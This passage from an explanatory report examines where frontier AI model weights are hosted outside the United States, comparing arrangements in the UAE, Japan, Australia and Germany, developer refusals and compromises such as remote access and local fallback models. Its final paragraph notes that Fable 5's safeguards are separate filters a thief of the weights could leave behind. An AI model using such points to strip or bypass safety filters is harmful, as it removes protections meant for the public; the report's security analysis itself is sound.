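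A planned service for the German public sector would involve a local operator more deeply. OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced it in September 2025, with a start due in 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. German officials would have a domestic operator and keep their data under German control, but OpenAI would have to trust one more company.

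The announcement did not specify which OpenAI models would be available or who would hold the keys to their weights. Control of the keys would largely determine whether the service could continue despite an American order to stop it.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Models | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and open-source models; versions not listed | Full assurances, design of the weight storage, who may enter |
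| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Not specified | Security level, use for unreleased models, emergency erasure |
| Amazon in Japan and Australia | Amazon | Some Claude models | Location and protection of each copy |
| SAP's service in Germany | Delos Cloud, under the 2025 plan | OpenAI models, not specified | Who holds the weights and their keys |

In three of the four cases, an American company runs or would run the machines. None of the public descriptions includes an independent test of whether a hostile state could steal the weights. A new host that asks for the same terms may find that they depended more on the developer's trust in a particular operator than on the country.

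### Has any developer refused a country over its networks?

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it refused to keep weights in a named country because of that country's networks. The closest cases have other explanations. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, but that policy concerns who owns the customer and who can use the models. OpenAI withdrew from Stargate UK, reportedly because of energy costs and regulation. The disruption to British testing of new models in 2026 followed pressure from the American government.

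The lack of public reports of such refusals is only weak evidence that they don't happen. A developer gains little by insulting a government that might still buy remote access, and explaining its reasons could reveal what it knows about an intrusion. It can build elsewhere without giving a reason, or cite electricity prices. Many countries may also never get far enough in negotiations to be refused.

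Most countries have small markets, scarce chips or too little spare electricity, and any of these would be enough to explain why they have no local copy of the weights. The lack of a copy therefore doesn't show that network security was the reason. A developer's list of supported countries doesn't settle this either, because it shows where people may use the model, not where the weights are stored.

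A government that doubts a developer's network-security reason for refusing to host weights there could ask what changes would make hosting acceptable. A developer with a real security concern should be able to name a change that would reduce it, such as running the site itself or keeping the weights in a separate enclave. If no change would help, the reason is probably commercial or political, or the developer doesn't trust the host government.

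### The compromises already in use

Remote access is the most common compromise, and it can look like local hosting. Some providers offer to store a customer's data in a chosen country, as OpenAI began doing for Europe and several Asian countries in 2025. Local storage alone does not require a local copy of the weights, because the provider may process requests elsewhere. A hospital that needs both storage and processing to stay in the country has to ask for both, and it can still lose access suddenly, as the June order showed.

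Another compromise is for the developer or a trusted cloud company to run a local site, as Microsoft does in the UAE and Amazon does in Australia. The host gets local processing, and the developer doesn't have to give administrator passwords to people it doesn't know well.

Some arrangements go further and put a closed model on the customer's own premises. Google, for example, offers Gemini on protected Nvidia machines. Given the limits of those chips, such arrangements suit only customers the developer has reason to trust.

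Older and smaller models are available on different terms. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. Any host can download and run them without OpenAI's permission, but they are less capable than OpenAI's leading closed models. That difference may matter little for translating forms or summarising records, but a security agency looking for new software flaws would notice it.

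A developer could also keep an older closed model at the local site and send harder requests to a newer model abroad. A health service might run routine summaries locally and use the remote model only for difficult cases that contain no patient names. If the foreign connection failed, the service would continue at lower quality. The host would have to test this fallback in advance, because software designed for the stronger model may not work properly with the weaker one.

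Adding safeguards to a frontier model does not make it safer to host. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, but the two shared an underlying model, and many of the safeguards were separate filters that a thief could leave behind. A developer that hosted Fable 5 at a site with doubtful security would therefore risk the theft of most of what makes Mythos 5 dangerous. To reduce the loss from theft, it would have to host less capable weights there.
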